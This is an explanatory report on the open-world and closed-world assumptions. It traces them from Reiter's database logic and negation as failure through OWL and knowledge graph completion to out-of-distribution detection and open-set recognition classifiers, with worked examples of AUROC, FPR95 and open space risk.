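# The open-world assumption and classifiers that can say they do not know an input

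## What does it mean for a classifier not to know an input?

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. One trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no other output. It may even do so with high confidence, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. For that to happen, the airplane only has to share some feature that separates cats from dogs in the training photographs.

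Under the closed-world assumption, anything not known to be true counts as false. A classifier that makes this assumption treats every input as belonging to one of its listed classes. Under the open-world assumption, something not known to be true may be true or false, and an input may belong to none of the listed classes.

The terms "open-world" and "closed-world" come from database logic. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a record which states that a software service passed its unit tests but doesn't mention whether it has approval for deployment. On an open-world reading the approval is unknown, while on a closed-world reading the service has no approval. The two readings differ only in whether the reader may treat the record as complete. In the cat-and-dog program, the list of classes corresponds to the record. If the list is treated as complete, a picture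 that doesn't show a cat must, by elimination, show a dog.

*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) says the closed-world assumption is often reasonable where the possible classes are well defined and unlikely to change. It is less reasonable for a public upload form, where users can submit any image. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users send selfies.

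### From scores to a label

Engineers train a classifier on training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. Each label is one of *K* classes; for the cat-and-dog program, *K* is 2. The classifiers in most of this literature are neural networks, which turn an input into *K* raw scores called logits, one for each class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the correct class tends to get the highest logit on the training examples.

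Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of class *k*, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. The classifier then returns the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

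If the network gives the airplane a logit of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", then since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the probability of "cat" is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88, and that of "dog" is 0.12. The program returns "cat". The formula divides all the probability between the two listed classes and leaves none for "neither".

To make "unknown" a possible output, engineers add a threshold and a detection score, which measures how familiar an input looks. If the score reaches the threshold, the program returns its chosen class. Otherwise it rejects the input, which means it returns "unknown" instead. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write the result as a function whose possible outputs are the ordinary labels plus one extra symbol for rejection. Depending on the application, a person may then take over, a machine may move to a safe state,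 or the user may get no answer.

The simplest detection score is the largest softmax probability. With a threshold of 0.90, the airplane, at 0.88, would be returned as "unknown", but so would a real dog that scored 0.85. Every threshold involves this trade-off. A common method is to choose the threshold that accepts 95% of a set of inputs from known classes, meaning classes with labelled examples in training. The resulting threshold depends on the classifier. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) shows two classifiers with a thousand classes each for which it was only 0.38.

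Papers differ in the direction of the score, which can confuse comparisons between them. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a high score to mean "familiar", as this report does. Bhatti and colleagues use a high score to mean "unfamiliar" and reject inputs that score above the threshold, as do Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The two rules are equivalent once the sign of the score is flipped.

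### Ambiguous, unknown and unfamiliar inputs

A low detection score does not reveal its own cause, and the right response depends on the cause.

If a photograph shows a cat and a dog asleep on the same sofa, both labels fit about equally well, so the softmax probabilities come out near one half each, even though the classifier was trained on both classes. Li and colleagues make this point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of which contain objects from several classes. A classifier's uncertainty about such a picture reflects which listed label to assign, not whether the picture is unlike its training data.

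Refusing to answer in this situation is called ambiguity rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons for it that more training data will not remove. The classes may overlap because the available measurements do not fully distinguish them. Or the chosen family of models may be unable to represent the true boundary between the classes, as when engineers fit a straight line to a curved boundary. Whether the program should refuse depends on how much harm a wrong label would do, and if the harm is small, it can return its best guess. A refusal here means that the program cannot decide between cat and dog, so a user who takes it to mean "neither" is mistaken.

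The airplane, by contrast, belongs to an unknown class, one that first appears when the program is in use, so no label on the list is correct. The only correct response is to reject it, however high the softmax probability of a known class. Rejecting an input because no known class fits is called novelty rejection. Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones.

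An input from an unknown class can look much like the training data. If a classifier is trained on dogs but not foxes, a fox may resemble the training dogs more closely than some breeds of dog do. Whether a class is unknown can also depend on how the known classes are named. One ImageNet class has several names, including "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. The everyday name covers a Sumatran orangutan but the scientific name does not, so Bitterwolf and colleagues do not count the animal as unknown.

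Suppose somebody uploads a blurred photograph of a dog to a classifier trained only on sharp photographs. The picture looks different from the training photographs, but its correct label is on the classifier's list. Zhang and colleagues use almost this example and say the program should still recognise the dog.

Researchers describe the airplane and the blurred dog as two kinds of distribution shift. Inputs drawn from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs drawn from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The airplane is an example of semantic shift, where inputs come from new classes, and the blurred dog is an example of covariate shift, where inputs from known classes look different from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, one for attributes that determine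 an object's category and one for attributes that can vary within a category. A picture can therefore shift along both axes at once, as a blurred airplane does.

Yang and colleagues write P(X) for the distribution of inputs and P(Y) for the distribution of labels. Covariate shift changes P(X) while the set of labels stays the same. In semantic shift, new classes appear, which changes both P(Y) and P(X). An increase in the proportion of dogs would also change P(Y), but without new classes it would not be semantic shift. Both shifts change the inputs, so an engineer who detects such a change cannot tell from that alone which shift has occurred.

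The terms used for rejection blur the same distinction. Hendrickx and colleagues define novelty rejection by dissimilarity from the training examples, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines it by the scarcity of training data in the region where the input falls. Both definitions cover the airplane, but they can also cover the blurred dog and the output of a broken sensor. Read strictly, they may not cover the fox. A program can compute an input's distance from the training data, but in these cases that distance does not reliably show whether any known class fits, which is what one wants to find out.

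Classifiers are usually expected to reject inputs from classes they were not trained on (semantic shift), while unfamiliar-looking inputs from known classes (covariate shift) are treated mainly as a test of how well the classifier generalises. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) restates this distinction. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) defends it by arguing that the primary goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution, and that a program that rejects every blurred image of a dog fails to do this.

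Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Doctors sometimes mark the skin with ink before they photograph a lesion. The list of diagnoses has not changed, so this is covariate shift, but the ink can hide or distort the visual cues on which the diagnosis depends. The classifier may then return a confident label without enough usable evidence. In their view, even a correct label would be a coincidence, and the program should flag the image. Yang and colleagues focus mainly on semantic shift, but allow a similar exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, and for game-playing systems whose designers never meant them to transfer to another environment.

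Anthony and colleagues are right that an image can belong to a listed class and still be unanswerable. They also report that ink marks and colour charts in the image substantially lowered their classifier's accuracy. That is a reason for caution, but a fall in average accuracy does not show that every marked image is beyond diagnosis, and they describe covariate shift as a continuum from harmless corruption to images on which the task no longer makes sense. The sensible test seems to be whether the input still contains what a competent observer would need. By this test, the program should answer "dog" for a slightly blurred photo of a dog, but should not diagnose a lesion hidden under ink. For images between these extremes, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

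### AUROC and FPR95 on ten photographs

Testers need inputs already labeled as known or unknown to measure how well a detection score separates the two. The ten inputs below are invented. The score is the largest softmax probability the cat-and-dog program assigns to each input, and the rows run from the most familiar input to the least.

| Photograph | Status | Score | Known photographs that score higher |
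|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sharp | known | 0.99 | |
| Dog, sharp | known | 0.97 | |
| Fox | unknown | 0.96 | 2 |
| Cat, sharp | known | 0.95 | |
| Dog, sharp | known | 0.91 | |
| Airplane | unknown | 0.88 | 4 |
| Dog, blurred | known | 0.78 | |
| Bicycle | unknown | 0.72 | 5 |
| Cat and dog on a sofa | known | 0.56 | |
| Car | unknown | 0.53 | 6 |

FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the program still accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a false positive is an unknown input accepted as known. Accepting five of the six known photographs here would give only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.56 to accept all six. At 0.56 the program also accepts the fox, the airplane and the bicycle, and rejects only the car. FPR95 is therefore 3 / 4, or 75%. Lower is better, and a perfect score is zero.

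AUROC, which does not require a threshold, is the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, with a tie counting as half. Six known and four unknown photographs make 24 pairs. The last column of the table counts the pairs in the right order: 2 for the fox, 4 for the airplane, 5 for the bicycle and 6 for the car. The total is 17, so AUROC is 17 / 24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

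The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold falls. In the example, each unknown photograph adds a strip under the curve that is one quarter wide and as high as the share of known photographs already accepted. The area is ¼ × (2/6 + 4/6 + 5/6 + 6/6), which is 17/24 again.

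The photograph of the sofa has a large effect on both numbers. Without it, five known photographs would remain and the threshold could stay at 0.78. Of the unknown photographs, only the fox and the airplane would pass, giving an FPR95 of 50%, and AUROC would rise to 16 / 20, or 0.80. An ambiguous picture of known animals makes the program look worse at spotting unknown inputs because the softmax score mixes the two kinds of doubt.

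Papers differ on which inputs count as "positive" when they report FPR95, so published values need to be checked for this. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats the known inputs as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat the unknown inputs as positive, and Bhatti and colleagues describe a threshold at which the program must reject 95% of the unknown inputs. For the ten photographs, that rule requires a threshold above 0.96 to reject the fox. This threshold also rejects four of the six known photographs, so the error rate is 67%, compared with 75% under the other convention. AUROC is 0.71 under either convention because it counts the same pairs.

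Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on whether the program labels the accepted photographs correctly. Both would stay the same if it called the blurred dog a cat with the same probability of 0.78. People who test open-set recognition therefore report accuracy on the known classes separately.

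## Where does the open-world assumption come from?

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, named the open-world and closed-world assumptions in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). He presented the work at a workshop in Toulouse in November 1977, and it appeared as a book chapter in 1978. It concerns programs that answer questions by returning whatever they can prove from a stored set of facts and rules. The designer of such a program has to decide what it should conclude when it finds no proof.

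Reiter's opening example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If he finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he infers that it does not. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* adds that inferring such negative facts is more practical than storing them, because the flights that do not exist vastly outnumber those that do. Air Canada does not fly directly from Vancouver to Moscow or from Toronto to Bombay, for example, and it would be hopeless to store every such pair.

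### Who does not teach B?

Reiter's main worked example has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, *A* to *C*. The database contains four facts about who teaches whom:

| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher a | teaches | teaches | |
| Teacher b | | teaches | |
| Teacher c | | | teaches |
| Teacher d | | | |

Under the open-world assumption, a program may return only what follows from the stored facts by ordinary logic. If a user asks "Who teaches B?", it returns *a* and *b*. If the user asks "Who does not teach B?", it returns nobody, because no stored fact implies that *c* or *d* does not teach B. Most people who read the table would answer *c* and *d*.

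An open-world program can give that answer only if somebody also stores the negative facts. Four teachers and three students make twelve pairs, and the table contains four of them. The other eight, which would have to be stored as negative facts, are a–C, b–A, b–C, c–A, c–B, d–A, d–B and d–C. The pairs c–B and d–B answer the question about student B, and the other six answer the same question about A and C.

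Storing eight extra facts is easy, but the number grows quickly with the size of the table. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) describes a table of orders with columns for order number, part, supplier, quantity and delivery date. An open-world version would need a negative fact for every combination of values that is not an order. For example, it would have to store that order 7348 is not for 57,942 units of a certain part from a certain supplier by 29 January 1990, which is of almost no use to anyone.

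Under the closed-world assumption, the designer stores only the positive facts, and the program treats any positive statement it can't derive from them as false. It then answers *c* and *d*.

Many databases also contain rules, so a fact can be missing from every table and still be true. In another of Reiter's examples, a rule says that a company called Foobar supplies all widgets. Foobar therefore supplies widget 1, although no row contains that pair. For this reason his general definition refers to what the database can prove. If *DB* is the database, the closed-world assumption adds to it the set

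$$N = \{\neg P(t) : DB \nvdash P(t)\}$$

Here *P* is any relation, such as "teaches", and *t* is any combination of listed individuals, such as (*c*, *B*). The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". An open-world answer must follow from *DB* alone, while a closed-world answer must follow from *DB* and *N* together.

The set *N* may be enormous, but Reiter proved that a program never has to write it out. As long as adding *N* causes no contradiction, a simple positive question such as "Who teaches B?" has the same answer under both assumptions. The program can then answer "Who does not teach B?" by taking the list of all teachers, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, and removing those it can prove teach B, {*a*, *b*}, which leaves {*c*, *d*}.

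Under the closed-world assumption, the meaning of a missing entry depends on which facts the designer chose to record. In Suchenek and Sunderraman's example, four of five orders are late. They prefer a table of punctual orders because it needs only one entry, while a table of late orders would need four. A sixth order that nobody has reported on would count as late if the table lists punctual orders and as punctual if it lists late ones, even though there is no evidence either way.

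### Negation as failure

Programmers were already using something like the closed-world rule. Reiter points out that in PLANNER and Prolog, two programming languages based on logic, "not P" means that the program cannot prove P. Clark (1978) gave this practice a logical justification in *Negation as Failure*, published in the same book as Reiter's chapter. His rule lets a program infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails.

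The justification depends on what programmers mean by their rules. Suppose a programmer writes that somebody is your grandparent if they are a parent of one of your parents. Read literally, the rule allows someone to be your grandparent in some other way, but the programmer almost certainly meant "if and only if". Clark's completed database adds the missing "only if" to every definition. He showed that every negative fact his negation-as-failure rule yields follows from the completed database by ordinary logic. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for a large class of programs: if the completed database implies that a particular fact is false, the search for a proof of that fact will fail after a finite number of steps.

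Grant and Minker (1989), in *Deductive database theories*, compare these approaches and find that Reiter's closed-world assumption permits the most negative conclusions. In an example like theirs, Anna will come to a party if Ben comes, Ben will come if Anna comes, and there are no other facts or rules. To prove that Anna is coming, a program has to prove that Ben is coming, which requires proving that Anna is coming, and so on forever. The attempt never fails, so Clark's rule gives no answer. The completed database implies only that they will both come or both stay away. Under Reiter's assumption neither is coming, because there is no proof that either is.

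Clark's rule also works only on questions about named individuals. A Prolog program cannot apply it directly to "Who does not teach B?", because the question contains an unknown. If the program looks for a proof that somebody teaches B, it finds *a*, so the negation fails, although *c* and *d* are correct answers. The program has to go through the list of teachers and test each one.

### A database that contains an "or"

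Suppose a database contains the single statement "*Pa* or *Pb*", which means that *a* or *b* has the property *P*. This might record that one of two suppliers provides a part when nobody knows which. The database proves neither *Pa* nor *Pb*, so the closed-world rule adds both "not *Pa*" and "not *Pb*", which together contradict the original statement. Reiter gives this example to show that the closed-world assumption can make a consistent database inconsistent.

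An open-world program can return "*a* or *b*" as an answer. Reiter's closed-world rule does not allow this because it treats any individual fact that cannot be proved as false.

He proved that the contradiction cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, where every statement contains at most one positive claim. Plain facts and rules of the form "if these things are true, then this one is true" meet this condition. The statement "*Pa* or *Pb*" does not, because it contains two positive claims.

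A model of a database is a set of facts that makes all of its statements true. Grant and Minker cite van Emden and Kowalski's 1976 theorem that the facts shared by all models of a Horn database are themselves a model. A Horn database therefore has one smallest model, and making the closed-world assumption amounts to assuming that this model describes the world. The database "*Pa* or *Pb*" has three models, {*Pa*}, {*Pb*} and {*Pa*, *Pb*}. These share no facts, and the empty set is not a model because it makes "*Pa* or *Pb*" false, so this database has no single smallest model.

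Being Horn is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Adding *Pa* to the database above doesn't make it Horn, but the closed-world rule then adds only "not *Pb*", which causes no contradiction. Reiter said he knew of no exact description of the databases that stay consistent.

Jack Minker proposed a more cautious rule in 1982, the generalised closed-world assumption. It lets a program assume that a fact is false only if the fact appears in no minimal model, meaning a model that contains no smaller model. In the example, the minimal models are {*Pa*} and {*Pb*}. Each fact appears in one of them, so the program cannot assume either is false. If the database also mentions an individual *c*, then *Pc* appears in neither model, and the program may conclude "not *Pc*". Grant and Minker note that the rule gives the same results as Reiter's on Horn databases, but that applying it takes a lot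 of computation.

Minker's rule removes the contradiction, but Suchenek and Sunderraman point out that it misses some statements that are true in all the minimal models. In both {*Pa*} and {*Pb*}, exactly one of *a* and *b* has the property, so "not both" is true in each. Minker's rule cannot derive "not both", because it never adds a negative fact about *a* or *b*. Suchenek proposed a stronger version that does, in which a program may assume any statement that does not allow it to prove new positive ones. Whether a designer should want that conclusion depends on the case, since if the "or" records which of two suppliers provides a part, both might provide it.

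### Closed world, closed domain and unique names

The answer {*c*, *d*} depends on more than the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, set out three separate assumptions behind an ordinary database and called the closed world by far the hardest of them to formalise. Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, states them as follows:

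- **Domain closure:** the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist.
- **Unique names:** individuals with different names are different individuals.
- **Closed world:** a relation holds only where the database implies that it does.

Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. If the school employs a fifth teacher, *e*, who isn't in the database, domain closure is false and the list {*c*, *d*} may be incomplete. If "*c*" is a second name for teacher *b*, *c* does teach B. If *d* teaches B but nobody entered that pair in the database, the list of teachers and their names are still correct, and only the closed-world assumption is false.

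Grant and Minker write domain closure as a formula,

$$\forall x\,(x = c_1 \vee x = c_2 \vee \dots \vee x = c_n)$$

where $c_1$ to $c_n$ are all the names in the database. It says that everything that exists has one of these names. Domain closure concerns which individuals exist, and the closed-world assumption concerns which relations hold between them, although a classifier's fixed list of classes resembles domain closure more closely. Unique names add a statement $c_i \neq c_j$ for every pair of different names.

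Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, shows how the assumptions work together. In his example, supplier A provides part $p_1$ and supplier B provides part $p_2$. He writes the closed-world assumption for this table as

$$\text{Supplies}(x,y) \leftrightarrow (x = A \wedge y = p_1) \vee (x = B \wedge y = p_2)$$

for all *x* and *y*. To conclude that B does not supply $p_1$, a program needs this formula and also the fact that A and B are different suppliers.

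Now suppose somebody supplies part $p_3$, but nobody knows who. Reiter gives the unknown supplier a new name, ω, and adds the pair (ω, $p_3$) to the formula. He does not state that ω differs from A or B, since it could be either. The program can still prove that A does not supply $p_2$, but it cannot prove that A does not supply $p_3$, because A might be ω.

If a user asks this database whether A supplies $p_3$, the result is empty. Reiter explains that an empty result here means "I don't know". To find out whether the answer is "no", the user has to ask whether A does *not* supply $p_3$. That result is empty too, so the database does not answer the question either way. A database can therefore have a complete list of pairs and still leave some questions unanswered, if it does not specify who the individuals in those pairs are.

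### Why OWL assumes an open world

In 2004, the World Wide Web Consortium published the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for describing classes of things and the relations between them so that programs can combine descriptions from many websites. OWL's designers chose the open-world assumption because anyone may publish further statements about the same things, and a program can never be sure that it has read them all.

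Under the open-world assumption, whatever a program derives from ten web pages also still follows after it reads an eleventh. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section, calls a logic monotonic if adding statements never removes a conclusion. Closed-world reasoning is non-monotonic. A program may conclude that *d* does not teach B, and then have to withdraw that conclusion when somebody enters the missing pair. On the web this would happen constantly.

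As a result, ontology authors have to write down things that a database designer takes for granted. If the teacher table were put into OWL, the question "Who does not teach B?" would again return nobody. To get *c* as an answer, the author could state that *c* teaches only student C and that B and C are different people. The second statement is necessary because OWL does not assume that different names refer to different people. Suppose the author adds a rule that each student has at most one teacher. The table gives student B two teachers, *a* and *b*, which looks like a mistake. Unless the author has declared *a* and *b* to be different people, an OWL program infers that they are the same person instead of reporting an error.

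Class hierarchies show the same contrast. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes a hierarchy in which dogs are mammals, and mammals and reptiles are kinds of animate thing. A typical AI program of the time would conclude that Fido the dog is not a reptile, because it found no path from "dog" up to "reptile". This does not follow in ordinary logic, because nothing in the hierarchy rules out an animal that is both a mammal and a reptile. For the same conclusion to follow in OWL, the author has to state that the two classes have no members in common. Reiter observes that most AI systems treated their hierarchies as closed worlds, often without making this explicit; the assumption was built into the procedure that searched the hierarchy.

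### Databases that are complete in parts

Many databases are complete on some subjects and incomplete on others. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues study databases that contain only true facts, but not every true fact. They add local closed-world assumptions that mark where such a database is complete.

In the teacher example, the school might confirm that it has recorded every teacher of student B, while its records for student C are unfinished. A program could then conclude that *c* and *d* do not teach B, but would have to leave open whether *a* teaches C. Users can also use these statements to judge whether a list of answers is complete. The list is complete if the question draws only on complete tables, but some answers may be missing if it also draws on an incomplete one.

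Grant and Minker describe the opposite method, which Minker and Perlis published in 1985. The database is closed by default, and the designer lists facts that a program must not assume to be false. If the school isn't sure whether *a* teaches C, it puts that pair on the protected list. The program then treats a fact as false only if it cannot prove the fact and the fact is not protected. Both this method and local closed-world assumptions require somebody to know where the gaps are. This method suits a database with a few known gaps, while local closed-world assumptions suit one with a few parts known to be complete.

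Reiter had made the same demand of the closed-world assumption as a whole. In 1977 he wrote that leaving out negative facts presumes total knowledge of the domain: "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school does not know whether *a* teaches C, he said, it may not represent negative facts by omission. He thought most applications met this condition. But if the people who keep the flight schedule in his example don't know whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, they make no entry, and a closed-world program will conclude that there is no such flight. People who rely on the schedule can't tell from it whether an entry is missing because nobody checked or because the flight does not exist, so they have to find out elsewhere whether the schedule is complete.

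## How did the assumption pass from databases to machine learning?

Two groups of machine-learning researchers adopted the terms "closed world" and "open world". One group trains programs to fill gaps in databases and, like Reiter, has to decide how to interpret a missing fact. The other works on computer vision and uses the terms to describe whether an image may show something that belongs to no listed class.

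### Learning from missing facts

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Leonard Nimoy, starred in, Star Trek). Most knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reports that Freebase, a graph that volunteers helped to build, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its rules required one.

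Engineers train programs to predict the missing triples. They need false examples as well as true ones, because a program that has seen only true triples may learn to accept everything. Knowledge graphs rarely store false triples, so engineers look for them among the absent ones. Under the closed-world assumption, every absent triple would count as false. Freebase had over 40 million entities and 35,000 kinds of relation, which makes more than $10^{19}$ possible triples. Almost all of them would become false examples, including an unknown number that are true.

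Nickel and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption. If the graph gives at least one object for a subject and relation, engineers treat every other object as false; otherwise, they leave all the objects unknown. Applied to Reiter's table of teachers, the rule makes a–C, b–A, b–C, c–A and c–B false and leaves all three pairs for *d* unknown, because *d* has no entries. The answer to "Who does not teach B?" is now *c*, with *d* undetermined.

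Under this rule, if the graph records one object for a subject and relation, engineers infer that it records all of them. This works for relations with only one correct object. If the graph lists Boston as Nimoy's birthplace, engineers can safely rule out every other city. The rule fails for films, because an actor with one recorded film has often made others. Denecker and colleagues' local closed-world assumptions avoid this problem, because somebody who knows the data states where it is complete.

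Another method avoids calling any particular absent triple false. It only requires a stored triple to score higher than an absent one by some margin. If the stored triple scores *f* and the absent one *f′*, a typical penalty is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + f' - f)$$

Scores of 3 and 1.5 give no penalty, and scores of 3 and 2.5 give a penalty of 0.5. The absent triple may still be true, but training treats it as less likely than the stored one.

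### When a correct prediction counts as an error

Missing facts also distort the tests of these programs. Testers usually hide some of the stored triples and check how highly the program ranks the hidden answers. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, tested one such program on which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The program ranked both hidden answers, swimming and sailing, fifth. (Two answers can share a rank because testers ignore the other listed answers when ranking each one.) The usual measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), averages one divided by the rank, so the program scored 20%.

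The four sports ranked above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping. All four were in the Games but missing from the graph. The researchers checked the program's first 30 predictions by hand and added the missing sports to the list of correct answers. The same ranking then scored 82%.

They also derived how missing answers affect the score in general. Suppose a question has *N* correct answers, the test lacks a share β of them, and the program recognises each correct answer with probability ℓ. The expected score is then roughly

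$$\text{MRR} \approx \frac{\ln \ell + \ln \beta + \ln(N+2) + 0.577}{\beta(N+1)}$$

If there are 43 correct answers and the answer list omits 35% of them, a program that recognises 70% of correct answers scores about 0.19. A perfect program scores about 0.22, though it would score 1 if the list were complete. Because a large improvement barely changes the score, chance can easily put the weaker program ahead. Under these conditions, testers would need at least 1,140 questions to reliably distinguish two programs whose recognition rates differed by five percentage points, and at least 28,500 if the rates differed by one.

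To check the theory, Yang, Lin and Zhang needed a graph with no missing facts, so they generated an artificial family tree containing 192,532 facts. They removed facts at random and tested 18 models. The scores flattened as the formula predicts, and some stronger models scored below weaker ones. They concede that a family tree, with its strict rules, may differ from a graph like Freebase. The Olympics example is a single question, so it does not show how large the error usually is.

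*Start from Zero* (2024) proposes a partial open-world assumption for such tests. Under this assumption, testers use similarities between relations to identify some predictions as false, so they do not have to count every prediction outside the graph as an error.

Yang, Lin and Zhang assume that the graph contains every entity and that only facts are missing. *Open-World Knowledge Graph Completion* (2017) drops that assumption. It cites Reiter for the closed-world assumption and takes the open-world assumption from research on probabilistic databases, but it tries to predict relations for entities that were not in the graph during training. In Reiter's terms, this relaxes domain closure, the assumption that the listed individuals are the only ones. "Open world" had therefore acquired a second meaning even among researchers who took the term directly from logic. The computer-vision meaning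 is closer to this second one because it also concerns an incomplete list, though of classes rather than entities.

### Open-set recognition

Researchers in face recognition already used the term "open set" for tests in which the person in front of the camera may not be in the stored gallery. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the general problem. They contrast it with systems that make "closed world assumptions", but do not cite Reiter. They do quote Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who complained in 2011 that some image datasets had become "closed worlds unto themselves". They probably took the phrase "closed world" from common use in AI, not directly from database logic.

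They define the problem for one class at a time. To recognise dogs, engineers have training images of dogs and of some other known classes, but the program will also meet classes that were absent from training. The task is to find a recognition function *f* that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

Here $R_E$ is the error on the training data, $R_O$ is the open space risk, and λ sets the balance between them. Open space is the region far from any training example, where engineers have no good basis for assigning a label. If $f(x)$ is 1 where the program answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, then

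$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $S_O$ is a large ball that contains the training dogs and *O* is the open space inside it. The numerator is the volume of open space that the program labels "dog", and the denominator is the whole volume that it labels "dog". Suppose that volume is 100 units, of which 20 lie near a training dog. The open space risk is 80 / 100, or 0.8. If engineers cut the labelled region to 25 units and keep the 20 near the dogs, it falls to 5 / 25, or 0.2.

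Open space risk measures volume and does not account for how often unknown inputs arrive or where they fall. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call it a qualitative description because engineers know nothing about the unknown classes during training. A fox that closely resembles the dogs in the training data may not lie in open space, so a program with an open space risk of zero could still call it a dog.

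Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the program has to identify. With 10 training classes, the same 10 as targets, and 50 classes in the test, the fraction is 20 / 60, its square root is about 0.58, and openness is about 42%. If the test contained only the 10 training classes, openness would be zero.

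The formula can give a negative value when engineers train on more classes than they want to identify. In an example from Geng and colleagues, with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, openness is about −5%. To fix this, they replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which raises the result to about 11% and leaves the 42% in the first example unchanged. Both versions only count classes, so forty unknown kinds of vehicle make a test of dog recognition as open as forty unknown kinds of wild dog, although the vehicles are presumably much easier to reject.

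### The 1-vs-set machine

Scheirer and colleagues built their own classifier on the support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM separates two groups of training examples with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap between them. An SVM trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", however far from the boundary it is. In Scheirer and colleagues' illustration, a raccoon falls on that side and is labelled "dog".

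Nearly all of the region labelled "dog" is then open space. Suppose a ball contains all the training examples, and a second ball has the same centre and twice the radius. In *d* dimensions, the larger ball has $2^d$ times the volume. A boundary through the centre cuts both balls in half, so the same ratio holds for the halves labelled "dog". With ten measurements per image, the open space risk is already 1 − 1/1,024, or 99.9%, and one of their image representations had 3,780 measurements.

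The 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane parallel to the first and answers "dog" only for inputs between the two. It starts with an ordinary SVM and places the planes so that the slab between them just contains the training dogs. It then moves the planes one training example at a time, as long as this lowers the combined risk. If *w* is the slab's width divided by the width needed to contain the training dogs, the main part of the open space term is

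$$w + \frac{1}{w}$$

This is smallest at *w* = 1, where it equals 2, and rises to 2.5 if the width doubles or halves. Training errors can outweigh it, so the planes may move inward if a bird lies inside the slab. Engineers can also adjust each plane by hand, using two further settings.

The slab still extends without limit in every direction parallel to the planes. Scheirer and colleagues argue that its open space risk is zero because its share of a ball approaches zero as the ball grows. But their formula divides by the labelled region, and by that measure an endless slab is almost entirely open space. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, similarly object that the method leaves a known class's space unbounded.

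For the main tests, Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on images from one collection, Caltech 256, and took the test images of all non-target classes from another, ImageNet. In the smaller of two experiments, each of 88 classes was the target in turn. They trained the classifier on 70 images of the target and 14 from each of five other classes, then tested it on 30 images of the target and 435 images of the other 87 classes. They point out that the testers know these "unknown" classes and only leave them out of training.

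They measured success by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that show the target) and recall (the share of target images accepted). Accuracy would be misleading because most of the images don't show the target. A classifier that finds only one of 100 dog images and correctly rejects 100,000 other images is 99.9% accurate, but its F-measure is only about 0.02.

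The 1-vs-set machine had a significantly higher F-measure than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison. All the binary classifiers did worse when trained on fewer classes. In the most open test, at 82% openness, the 1-vs-set machine wrongly accepted 8,129 fewer images than the linear SVM. On a face test, the two methods performed about equally when everyone tested was one of 12 enrolled people, but differed widely when strangers were included.

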